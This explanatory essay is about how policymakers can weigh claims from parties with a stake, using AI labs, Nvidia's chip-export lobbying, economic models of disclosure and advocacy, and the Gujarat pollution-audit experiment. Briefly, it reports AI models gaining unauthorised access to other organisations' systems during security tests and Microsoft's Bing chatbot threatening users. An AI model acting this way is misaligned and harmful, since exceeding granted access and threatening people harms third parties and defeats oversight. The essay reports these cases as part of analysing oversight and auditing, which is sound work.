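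Anthropic did benefit somewhat from refusing. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig praised its "integrity and principle", and such praise helps with recruitment. The direct loss may also have been limited, since Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But the company later warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. A lab that only pretended to care about surveillance would probably have signed the contract, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about military uses. The refusal has little bearing, however, on how much to believe the company about Chinese chips.

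### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

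Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group's model put the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The delay is so short because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research, so it has a reason to find voluntary steps inadequate. But he said that the model probably underestimates the delay a little. He also called "non-negligible" another of Amodei's promises, that Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones for 14 days after training it. Lifland estimated that this wait, if kept up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

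The two men were measuring different things. Lifland estimated how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, whereas the strength of the signal depends on what the delay cost Anthropic. Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI by releasing a model six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Still, if research barely slowed, the commercial loss was probably modest too.

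*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This does not show that the delay cost nothing, because investors had probably heard about it already and may have been reacting to something else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported on 19 November that the company disclosed a pretraining delay in its share prospectus.

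The delay might not have been real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's paragraph on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay, but independent evaluators might be able to find out, since Anthropic has begun giving them roughly the access an employee has.

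Staffing changes are harder to explain as a gap in the schedule, because people doing safety work aren't working on the next product. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety work.

Critics also objected that the steps were too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. That may be a fair complaint about safety, but it does not show that Amodei is insincere. Another LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, explained why a worried lab might do only a little. If the lab thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and only 60% in a rival's,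 stopping alone would be a bad bet.

We would expect a short delay both from a frightened lab that doesn't want to fall behind and from a lab that only wants good publicity, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. A delay of a year would have been much stronger evidence of fear, because a lab that only wanted publicity would not wait that long for it.

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences other companies makes these signals harder to interpret. He says that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, that other companies become interested in the practice when they lose candidates over it, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. If he is right, safety measures partly pay for themselves. That is good for safety, because companies that care only about money will adopt them too, but it also means that adopting them reveals less about what a company believes.

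### Whether warnings are candour or advertising

AI labs often warn that their own products are dangerous, and people disagree about why. Some think the labs are being candid. Others think they are advertising, since a system powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds capable of ordinary business tasks, or that they want rules that newer or smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had pressed for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, described the charge that Amodei was protecting his market position but did not believe it. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, called Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry "dubious" and wrote of "civilized self-deception",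 so if Goertzel is right, Amodei could be both sincere and self-serving.

Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, well before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests cannot have caused his original worry. They could still have affected which remedies he favours.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Their support is evidence against the view that such warnings are meant to hobble competitors, since they presumably did not see the call as a trap. However, they all run large labs and might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, but slower AI development could mean fewer chip sales, so his dissent should be discounted too.

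The rules Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic. They include mandatory testing, evaluators inside the company and a government power to block new models before release. Mandatory testing may still suit an established lab, but a power to block models threatens a company whose business depends on releasing them.

Anthropic's share prospectus is a good place to compare the readings because the company wrote it for people whose money it wanted. It warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But every company that goes public has to list its risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. The length of the list is poor evidence of candour because a long list protects the company.

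Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had been too mild, playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing can be extreme by Wall Street's standards and still mild compared with Amodei's essays. If so, Anthropic softened its warnings for investors, which counts against the view that the warnings are mainly a pitch to them. It also suggests that the filing was not completely candid.

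An official can learn more by separating general warnings from specific admissions. A lab that has built its reputation on safety would say that AI is dangerous almost whatever its latest tests showed. If it would say so 95% of the time when its models were dangerous and 80% of the time when they weren't, the ratio is only about 1.2. But Mills also reported an admission that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. A company might disclose only half of such incidents, but it would hardly ever invent one. Even if it invented one 2% of the time, the ratio would be 25.

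Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. As in *Williamson*, the damaging admission does not make the reassurance that follows it more credible. The official should believe that the break-ins happened and ask for the logs before accepting the explanation.

If a lab would have warned of a danger whether or not it was real, the warning is not evidence for or against the danger. Calling the warnings marketing therefore doesn't justify concluding, as people sometimes do, that the danger is imaginary.

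### Mixed interests, guessed numbers and hidden stakes

Discounting is simplest when a speaker's interests all favour one answer, but they often don't. The firm that wanted subsidies might also be about to sell shares, and telling investors that a foreign rival is ahead could lower the price. That would make the firm less likely to raise a false alarm. If the official lowered the estimated chance of a false alarm from 60% to 30%, the firm's announcement would raise the probability that its claim is true to 58% instead of 40%. An AI lab has similarly mixed interests when it issues a warning, which may attract recruits and frighten customers. Listeners who notice only one of these interests can discount a claim too heavily.

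As with the chip lobbyist, the result depends heavily on a guess about false alarms. The table changes only the chance of a false alarm and keeps the 30% starting point and the 95% chance that the firm would report a real lead.

| Chance the firm says the rival is ahead when it isn't | Probability after the firm speaks | Probability after the firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% |
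| 90% | 31% | 18% |

An official who dislikes chip exports could put Nvidia's chance of a false alarm at 90% and Anthropic's at 30%, and would then leave any hearing with the same opinions as before. The official can guard against this by writing down the numbers before the witnesses speak and explaining any difference between companies with similar sums at stake. Track records and measured effects of funding can replace some of the guesswork. Without them, the official mainly learns from the arithmetic which assumption determines the result.

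Discounting claims by declared interest also rewards speakers who hide their interests. In the original example, the claim was worth 40% from the firm and 77% from the analyst. A firm that secretly paid an analyst to make the claim could gain 37 percentage points, while an honest competitor that testified under its own name would get the full discount.

Officials who know that this happens have to trust all analysts less. Suppose a quarter of the apparently independent analysts speak for the firm, and the official can't tell which. An analyst then has about an 84% chance of saying the rival is ahead if that is true, and a 22.5% chance if it is false. The ratio drops from 8 to 3.7, and an analyst's claim raises the probability that the rival is ahead to only 61%, which is 16 points lower than if all of them were independent. Honest analysts lose credibility because others took the firm's money,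 so they have their own reason to want every witness's funding made public.

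## The view that opposed interests should be set against each other

An official can listen to two lobbyists who want opposite things instead of guessing how biased one of them is. American and British courts work this way. Each side's lawyer looks for evidence and witnesses that help their case and questions the other side's witnesses, and nobody expects either lawyer to be neutral. The judge or jury hears about the weak points in each case from the opposing side, which has the most to gain by exposing them.

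Officials can seldom hear only from neutral people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) point out in *Persuasion*, a survey of research on the subject, that a large share of the information behind economic and political decisions comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Some scholars find this no more worrying than the self-interest of Adam Smith's butchers and bakers, who feed the town while working for themselves. But a butcher with no competitors may sell poor meat, and economists have studied whether an official who hears from only one lobbyist similarly gets poor information.

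### Why hiding bad news can fail

The best-known answer comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who assume in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) that interested parties can withhold facts but cannot forge them. In an example from *Strategic Argumentation*, a lobbyist can hide an unfavourable analysis but cannot change its results. This differs from cheap talk, in which the listener cannot check anything the speaker says.

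Suppose an outside laboratory has tested how well a chipmaker's tracking system resists tampering. It gives the system a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and every score is equally likely. The chipmaker wants the official to think well of the system and can either show the laboratory's certificate or say nothing.

At first the official might assume that a silent company has the average score, 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then show its certificate. Once the official realises this, only companies with a 1, 2 or 3 could be silent, so the estimate drops to 2, and a company with a 3 has a reason to show its certificate too. The table shows the reasoning through to its end.

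| Scores that silence could be hiding | Official's estimate if the company is silent | Scores the company would now reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this *unravelling*. The official can skip the intermediate steps by assuming the worst about whatever the company withholds. Every company that scored above 1 then does better by showing its certificate, so the official always learns the score. The same rule works for vague claims. If the company says only that it scored "at least 3", the official should assume it scored exactly 3, because a company with a 4 would have said so.

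One interested party can therefore be enough. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the party's preferences. The official has to know that the test exists, or they won't notice when the company leaves it out. They also have to know what the company wants, because a company that wanted a subsidy to improve its tracking would hide the high scores instead. Finally, they have to draw the right conclusion from the company's silence, which volunteers in laboratory experiments often fail to do.

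Unravelling also stops early if the company might honestly have nothing to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it never had the system tested, and that a company that didn't can't prove it. If the company stays silent, the official's best estimate is about 2.6, the average for untested systems and those that scored 1 or 2. A company with a 1 or a 2 does better by keeping quiet, since the official can't tell it from one that never ran the test. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime, and a customer who doesn't know whether he has other charts.

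### What a second advocate adds

Many listeners take whatever they see at face value and conclude nothing from what is missing. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition among interested parties is not generally enough to protect them. For example, two chipmakers that sell to China may compete for every customer, but both want the official to think that tracking works, so neither will volunteer the bad score.

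A naive official does much better if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, this means that whenever the official is about to make a mistake, somebody who can prove the facts would prefer the correct decision. Suppose the tracking system scored a 3 and both the chipmaker and an opponent of exports have the certificate. The opponent gains by producing it if the official believes the score is 4, and the chipmaker gains by producing it if the official believes the score is 2. The official reaches the right answer without having to be suspicious of anyone, or even knowing which way each party leans. When interests are less opposed than this, the official needs both competition and scepticism.

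The opponent has to be able to get the evidence. In the example where the chipmaker had only a 50% chance of holding a test result, the official never saw a score of 1 or 2. An opponent with its own 50% chance of getting the result is a large improvement, but the official still misses those scores half the time.

Opposed interests can also help when nobody can check the claims. *Strategic Communication Games* analyses a form of cheap talk with two speakers and finds that a listener can learn the whole truth only if the speakers are biased in opposite directions.

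### Why partisans may search harder

So far we have assumed that the evidence already exists and someone only has to reveal it. In practice, someone has to find it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that paying two partisans to do this can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard an investigator is looking, and can link pay only to the decision that follows.

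Suppose an agency might tighten a chip rule, loosen it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to tighten it costs $10,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, as does a search for reasons to loosen it. The agency changes the rule only if it gets strong evidence on one side and none on the other.

The agency could hire a neutral investigator and pay a bonus whenever the rule changes. An investigator who does one of the two searches has a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because the rule stays the same if the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, just as it does if they find none. The second search costs $10,000, so the bonus has to be $125,000 to make the extra 8 percentage points worth it. The agency would then pay $60,000 on average for two searches that cost $20,000 in total.

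The agency could instead hire one advocate for tightening and one for loosening, and pay each a bonus only for winning. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, when they find something and their opponent doesn't. A bonus of about $41,700 therefore covers the cost of the search on average, and the agency pays the two advocates an average of $20,000 in total. If each search succeeded half the time, the neutral investigator would have a 50% chance of the bonus after either one search or two, so no bonus of this kind would persuade them to do both.

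The neutral investigator also has a reason to be dishonest. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides can win the bonus by hiding the evidence for one of them. Advocates hide evidence too, but each has an opponent who is looking for it.

This is a good argument for advocates when an employer can judge only results. It is weaker when a supervisor can tell how thorough an investigator's report is, or when investigators care about their reputation for thoroughness. It also depends on advocates winning by finding evidence. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a news report on an earlier set of proposals, said Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the next year. It described a lobbying campaign that portrayed the limits, which Republicans had proposed, as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". If calling opponents paranoid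 works, a company has less reason to spend money finding facts.

### Nvidia and Anthropic as opponents

On chip exports, Nvidia and Anthropic are close to being the opposed parties in the model. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* explains that selling more chips abroad increases Nvidia's market share but gives foreign developers more resources to compete with American ones. According to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, Nvidia opposed a Biden-era export rule that Anthropic supported as a way to stop smuggling.

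Their disagreement helps an official see which facts matter. Huang argued to Patel that China already had the energy, the chips and the researchers. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the company's answer to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) agreed about energy, saying that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He also called China's pool of AI talent formidable. But he said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made far more of them, probably about a hundred times as many. An official who reads both can spend less time on power stations and more on checking the record of Chinese chip production to find out who was right.

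But Anthropic can't prove much about what Nvidia knows best, because it has no access to Nvidia's customer records. Some of the most damaging facts about the H200 sales came from the press and Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a New York Times investigation that found the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. On 19 November the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

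American courts deal with this problem by making each side hand over relevant documents before a trial. They also generally stop a lawyer from arguing the case to the judge in private. Congress has no such rule for lobbyists. Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that some Democrats complained of being shut out when Huang met Republicans on Capitol Hill. One lawmaker said that anyone looking for objective advice on selling to China should not ask Huang. If Milgrom and Roberts are right, Huang doesn't need to be objective, as long as an informed opponent can hear what he says and answer it.

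The judge also needs to want the right answer, and here the government has money at stake. Lawfare reports that the policy of selling chips to China brings the US Treasury a 25% tariff, which would be $600 million on the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter. An official who has already decided can also ignore good arguments from both sides. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler pushed staff to approve the exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

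### Anthropic's break with the trade association

Trade associations can hide disagreements that an official needs to know about. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) over a letter in which ITI asked Congress to take three export-control bills out of the annual defence policy bill. Curi (2026) described the bills in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips before the Commerce Department could approve sales to adversaries. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets.

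A committee that read only ITI's letter might have counted Anthropic, then still a member, among the opponents of bills that Anthropic supported. After Anthropic left, ITI said that its membership was "aligned" against the bills and called this a "broad consensus position". An association can more easily claim that everyone agrees once a dissenting member has gone.

The letter is also weak evidence of what the remaining members think. They include Google and OpenAI, which both sell AI models that compete with Chinese ones. If chip exports strengthen those competitors, as AI Frontiers argues, both companies have some reason to side with Anthropic. An official who wanted to know their views would have had to ask each company separately.

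### OpenAI's shifting position

OpenAI once took Anthropic's side. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) traces how its position changed. In March 2025 the company told the government that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". That October it sent a letter requesting looser export rules for some safety-testing work. By June 2026 its proposed federal framework had one line on strengthening export controls, which did not name China. In October 2026 congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pressing for limits, just as supporters of the defence bill amendments were counting on its help. One aide said the company's silence was helping Nvidia.

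Nvidia had become much more important to OpenAI in the meantime. It completed a $30 billion investment in the lab in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. A customer may be reluctant to argue against a supplier that has invested so much in it, even if the supplier doesn't ask it to keep quiet. *OpenAI Shows Us the Money*, a discussion on LessWrong, had already raised the possibility that OpenAI would avoid talking about AI risk for fear of losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

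The money may not explain OpenAI's silence. A lobbyist told Politico that OpenAI "got the message" and that there was no appetite for challenging the president, who was close to Huang. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, which kept campaigning against Nvidia's sales, so its investments don't always keep companies quiet. Anthropic can be bolder partly because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

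Nvidia can also put pressure on customers it doesn't own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia set foreign cloud companies a threshold of 51% of revenue from outside China. Nvidia did this to limit Chinese access to its chips, but a supplier that can set conditions on where its customers earn revenue could probably also discourage them from testifying against it.

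An official could not safely infer from OpenAI's silence that it no longer had anything good to say about export controls. That inference only works if the listener knows what the silent party wants, and even some of OpenAI's staff did not know what the company wanted. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that Noam Brown, a senior research scientist at OpenAI, asked colleagues in a company Slack channel, "What is our policy on chip exports?"

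OpenAI soon changed its position again. On 13 November, Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was backing the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. This was much safer by then. Huang had resigned the day before in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and members of both parties were criticising the chip sales. Nvidia reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump lobbied its board. OpenAI's support may well have been sincere, but Congress had needed it in October, when fewer people were willing to oppose Nvidia.

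### Shared interests and missing advocates

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about who should get American chips, but they agree on other points that affect their income. Chhabra told the senators that the AI race was "ours to lose" and that the government should bring the best capabilities of all the leading American labs, which include Anthropic, into the military and intelligence agencies. Nvidia's spokesman said that national security benefits when approved businesses "can buy American", according to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. Both companies would gain if the government thought AI urgent enough to justify large public spending.

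Milgrom and Roberts's condition therefore fails on the question of urgency. Suppose the true urgency of the race is 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, an official believes it is 4, and higher numbers mean bigger budgets for AI. Neither company gains by correcting the official, even if both have the evidence to do so. Their agreement about Chinese electricity is also less reassuring than it seems, because both would benefit if Washington responded by expanding the power supply for American data centres. An official would do better to check the 400 gigawatts against energy statistics than to rely on that agreement.

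People who want to spend the money on something else can sometimes supply the missing opposition. During the Cold War, the US Army and Navy disputed Air Force estimates of Soviet missiles, partly because the services were competing for the same budget. Other industries and government departments could challenge the case for AI spending for the same reason, though they may know too little about AI to find the errors.

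Two opponents can also leave a good option unmentioned. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States could offer other countries access to its AI by renting out chips that stay in American data centres. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to Chinese customers, while Chhabra wanted to stop those customers from either buying chips or using them remotely. An official who heard only from Nvidia and Chhabra might not learn that renting was possible.

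Some of the people a policy can hurt have nobody to represent them at the hearing. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes Russian drones that used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module, to choose when to strike. Drones of this type killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Nvidia said that it did not sell Jetson products in Russia but that they were available in resale markets. Anthropic's commercial quarrel with Nvidia is about the large chips that rival labs use to train and run models, so it gave Anthropic little reason to investigate these modules. Ukrainian investigators examined them after they had turned up in Russian weapons.

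Governments can pay for an advocate when the people affected can't. Many American states fund an office to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office doesn't have to be neutral, since the company can argue the other side. A similar office for AI policy could argue for people whom exported chips might harm, or for taxpayers when every company at the hearing wants more public spending. But it would need access to companies' records and a budget that doesn't depend on the officials it is trying to persuade.

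## The view that policy should rest on people without a stake

A fourth view is that officials should get their facts from people who gain nothing from the answer. Companies could still lobby, but someone else would do the measuring. This differs from having the government pay an advocate, who would still argue for one side and leave officials to judge the argument.

### Why more reports do not cure a shared bias

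Suppose an official wants to know how well a Chinese chip performs compared with an H200, and the true answer is 50%. Analysts who profit from looser export controls all overstate it by the same amount, b. Each also makes a random error of about 10 percentage points. The average of n reports is then wrong by about

b ± 10/√n

Averaging 100 reports reduces the random error to 1 point but doesn't reduce b. If b is 20 points, the official will be confident in a figure near 70%. Subtracting 20 would fix this, but an official who guesses that b is 10 will still be 10 points too high. The average of four reports from analysts with no stake would typically be off by 5 points.

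Hearing from both sides does not reliably cancel out their biases. If one company overstates a figure by 20 points, its opponent understates it by 5, and neither can prove its case, a policymaker who takes the midpoint will still be 7.5 points too high.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a similar problem about AI research. It responds to politicians, investors and academics who wanted strong evidence of harm before governments regulated AI. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that regulation would affect, and they can keep unwelcome findings to themselves. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong.

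*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers, was one of the calls for strong evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A disclaimer added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

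The other twelve authors signed the same article, so the ties don't show that money produced its conclusions. But a policymaker who read only the article could not have known to discount it for its authors' interests.

Casper and colleagues think governments should respond to poor evidence by requiring better evidence. They propose fifteen rules. One would require developers of the most advanced models to have an independent third party assess the risks. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required this, although China, the EU and South Korea partly did. Most of the other rules would require developers to document their own work, so the proposal also relies on interested parties, though they would have a legal duty to report.

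### Regulatory capture

People who favour independent evidence often worry about *regulatory capture*. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company has not captured policy if it persuades Congress to pass a good law, or if it lobbies for a bad law that fails to pass.

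The researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 of them, the experts said that industry influences American AI policy through agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out small competitors.

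Discounting claims from people who stand to profit does little to counter agenda-setting, because there may be no claim to discount. A committee that spends a year on whether China will catch up in AI may never ask who is liable when an American model causes harm. Technical detail can have a similar effect. A former congressional staffer compared debating AI companies on technical points to debating strategy with the military, which "knows way more about all those stats".

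Most of the experts did not think AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues also contacted nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI models, so the interviews show what informed outsiders suspect. Company employees might have been less frank, but they would have known what their lobbyists were trying to achieve.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. By Wei's definition, these are evidence of capture only where the resulting policy was bad for the public. That is hard to show when people disagree about what the policy should achieve, and Wei's experts suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation.

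### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence for independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement. Their two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

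Under the existing system, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed how they were audited in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose or dismiss its own. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500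 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the researchers found that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants were over the limit but had a passing report, which means more than half of the 93 passing reports were false. The auditors also reported suspiciously many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

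| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The auditors also had a financial stake, at least by the second year, when they earned more for being accurate.

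Pollution fell as well, and about six months after the last audits it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

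The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive".

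Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator's 2015 guidelines require random assignment. 3ie reports that the new scheme also includes fixed fees and rechecking. Both organisations have a reason to promote the result, since J-PAL is the researchers' own network and 3ie funded the study, but anyone can check what the guidelines require.

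### What an equivalent for AI would look like

A similar system for AI would stop labs from choosing who tests their models. A public body or nonprofit would pick a qualified evaluator at random and pay a fixed fee from a fund that all the labs paid into. A second team would rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, and evaluators whose results were confirmed would earn more.

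Koivula and Tlaie propose part of this in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Leading labs would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a given lab after a set period. Assessors would have less reason to please the lab, but they could still do careless work because the plan doesn't include random back-checks or pay for accuracy.

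Pollution is also easier to check than most claims by AI labs. A second team with access to the same model can rerun a test of whether that model can break into a computer system. But whether the model is safe enough to release is a judgment, and people who accept the same test results may disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Nobody can check a forecast of Chinese chip production until the forecast date arrives. The Gujarat method therefore suits claims about what a model does now much better than it suits most strategic claims.

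### Who pays AI evaluators now

In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited organisation pays the auditor, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Gujarat's plants also paid their own auditors before the experiment.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, avoids taking money from AI labs. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which let it use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering.

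Free use of the models could create two problems. A lab could withdraw it from an evaluator whose reports it disliked. And if an evaluator uses a lab's model to help check that same model, both may miss the same faults. Suppose the lab's own checks miss 10% of faults and the evaluator's checks also miss 10%. If the misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%:

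0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

So an evaluator can be financially independent and still not provide a fully independent check.

Evaluators also need labs to give them access. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and outsiders could not have done the work without their cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

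The paper recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that labs can't seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the labs. Some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and could gain business if governments required more audits, so their claim that audits are needed deserves less weight too.

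### What Congress and agencies do with interested testimony

The US Congress mostly hears from interested witnesses and asks them to disclose some of their interests. Under House rules, a witness who does not speak for a government must submit a CV and list any federal grants or contracts and any foreign government funding from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. The witness must also say whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

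These rules don't always cover private money. If a chipmaker funds a think tank's research programme and a fellow from that programme testifies about chip exports, the fellow doesn't have to disclose the grant unless they also hold a position at the company. The fellow would have to disclose a $50,000 federal grant for research on the same subject.

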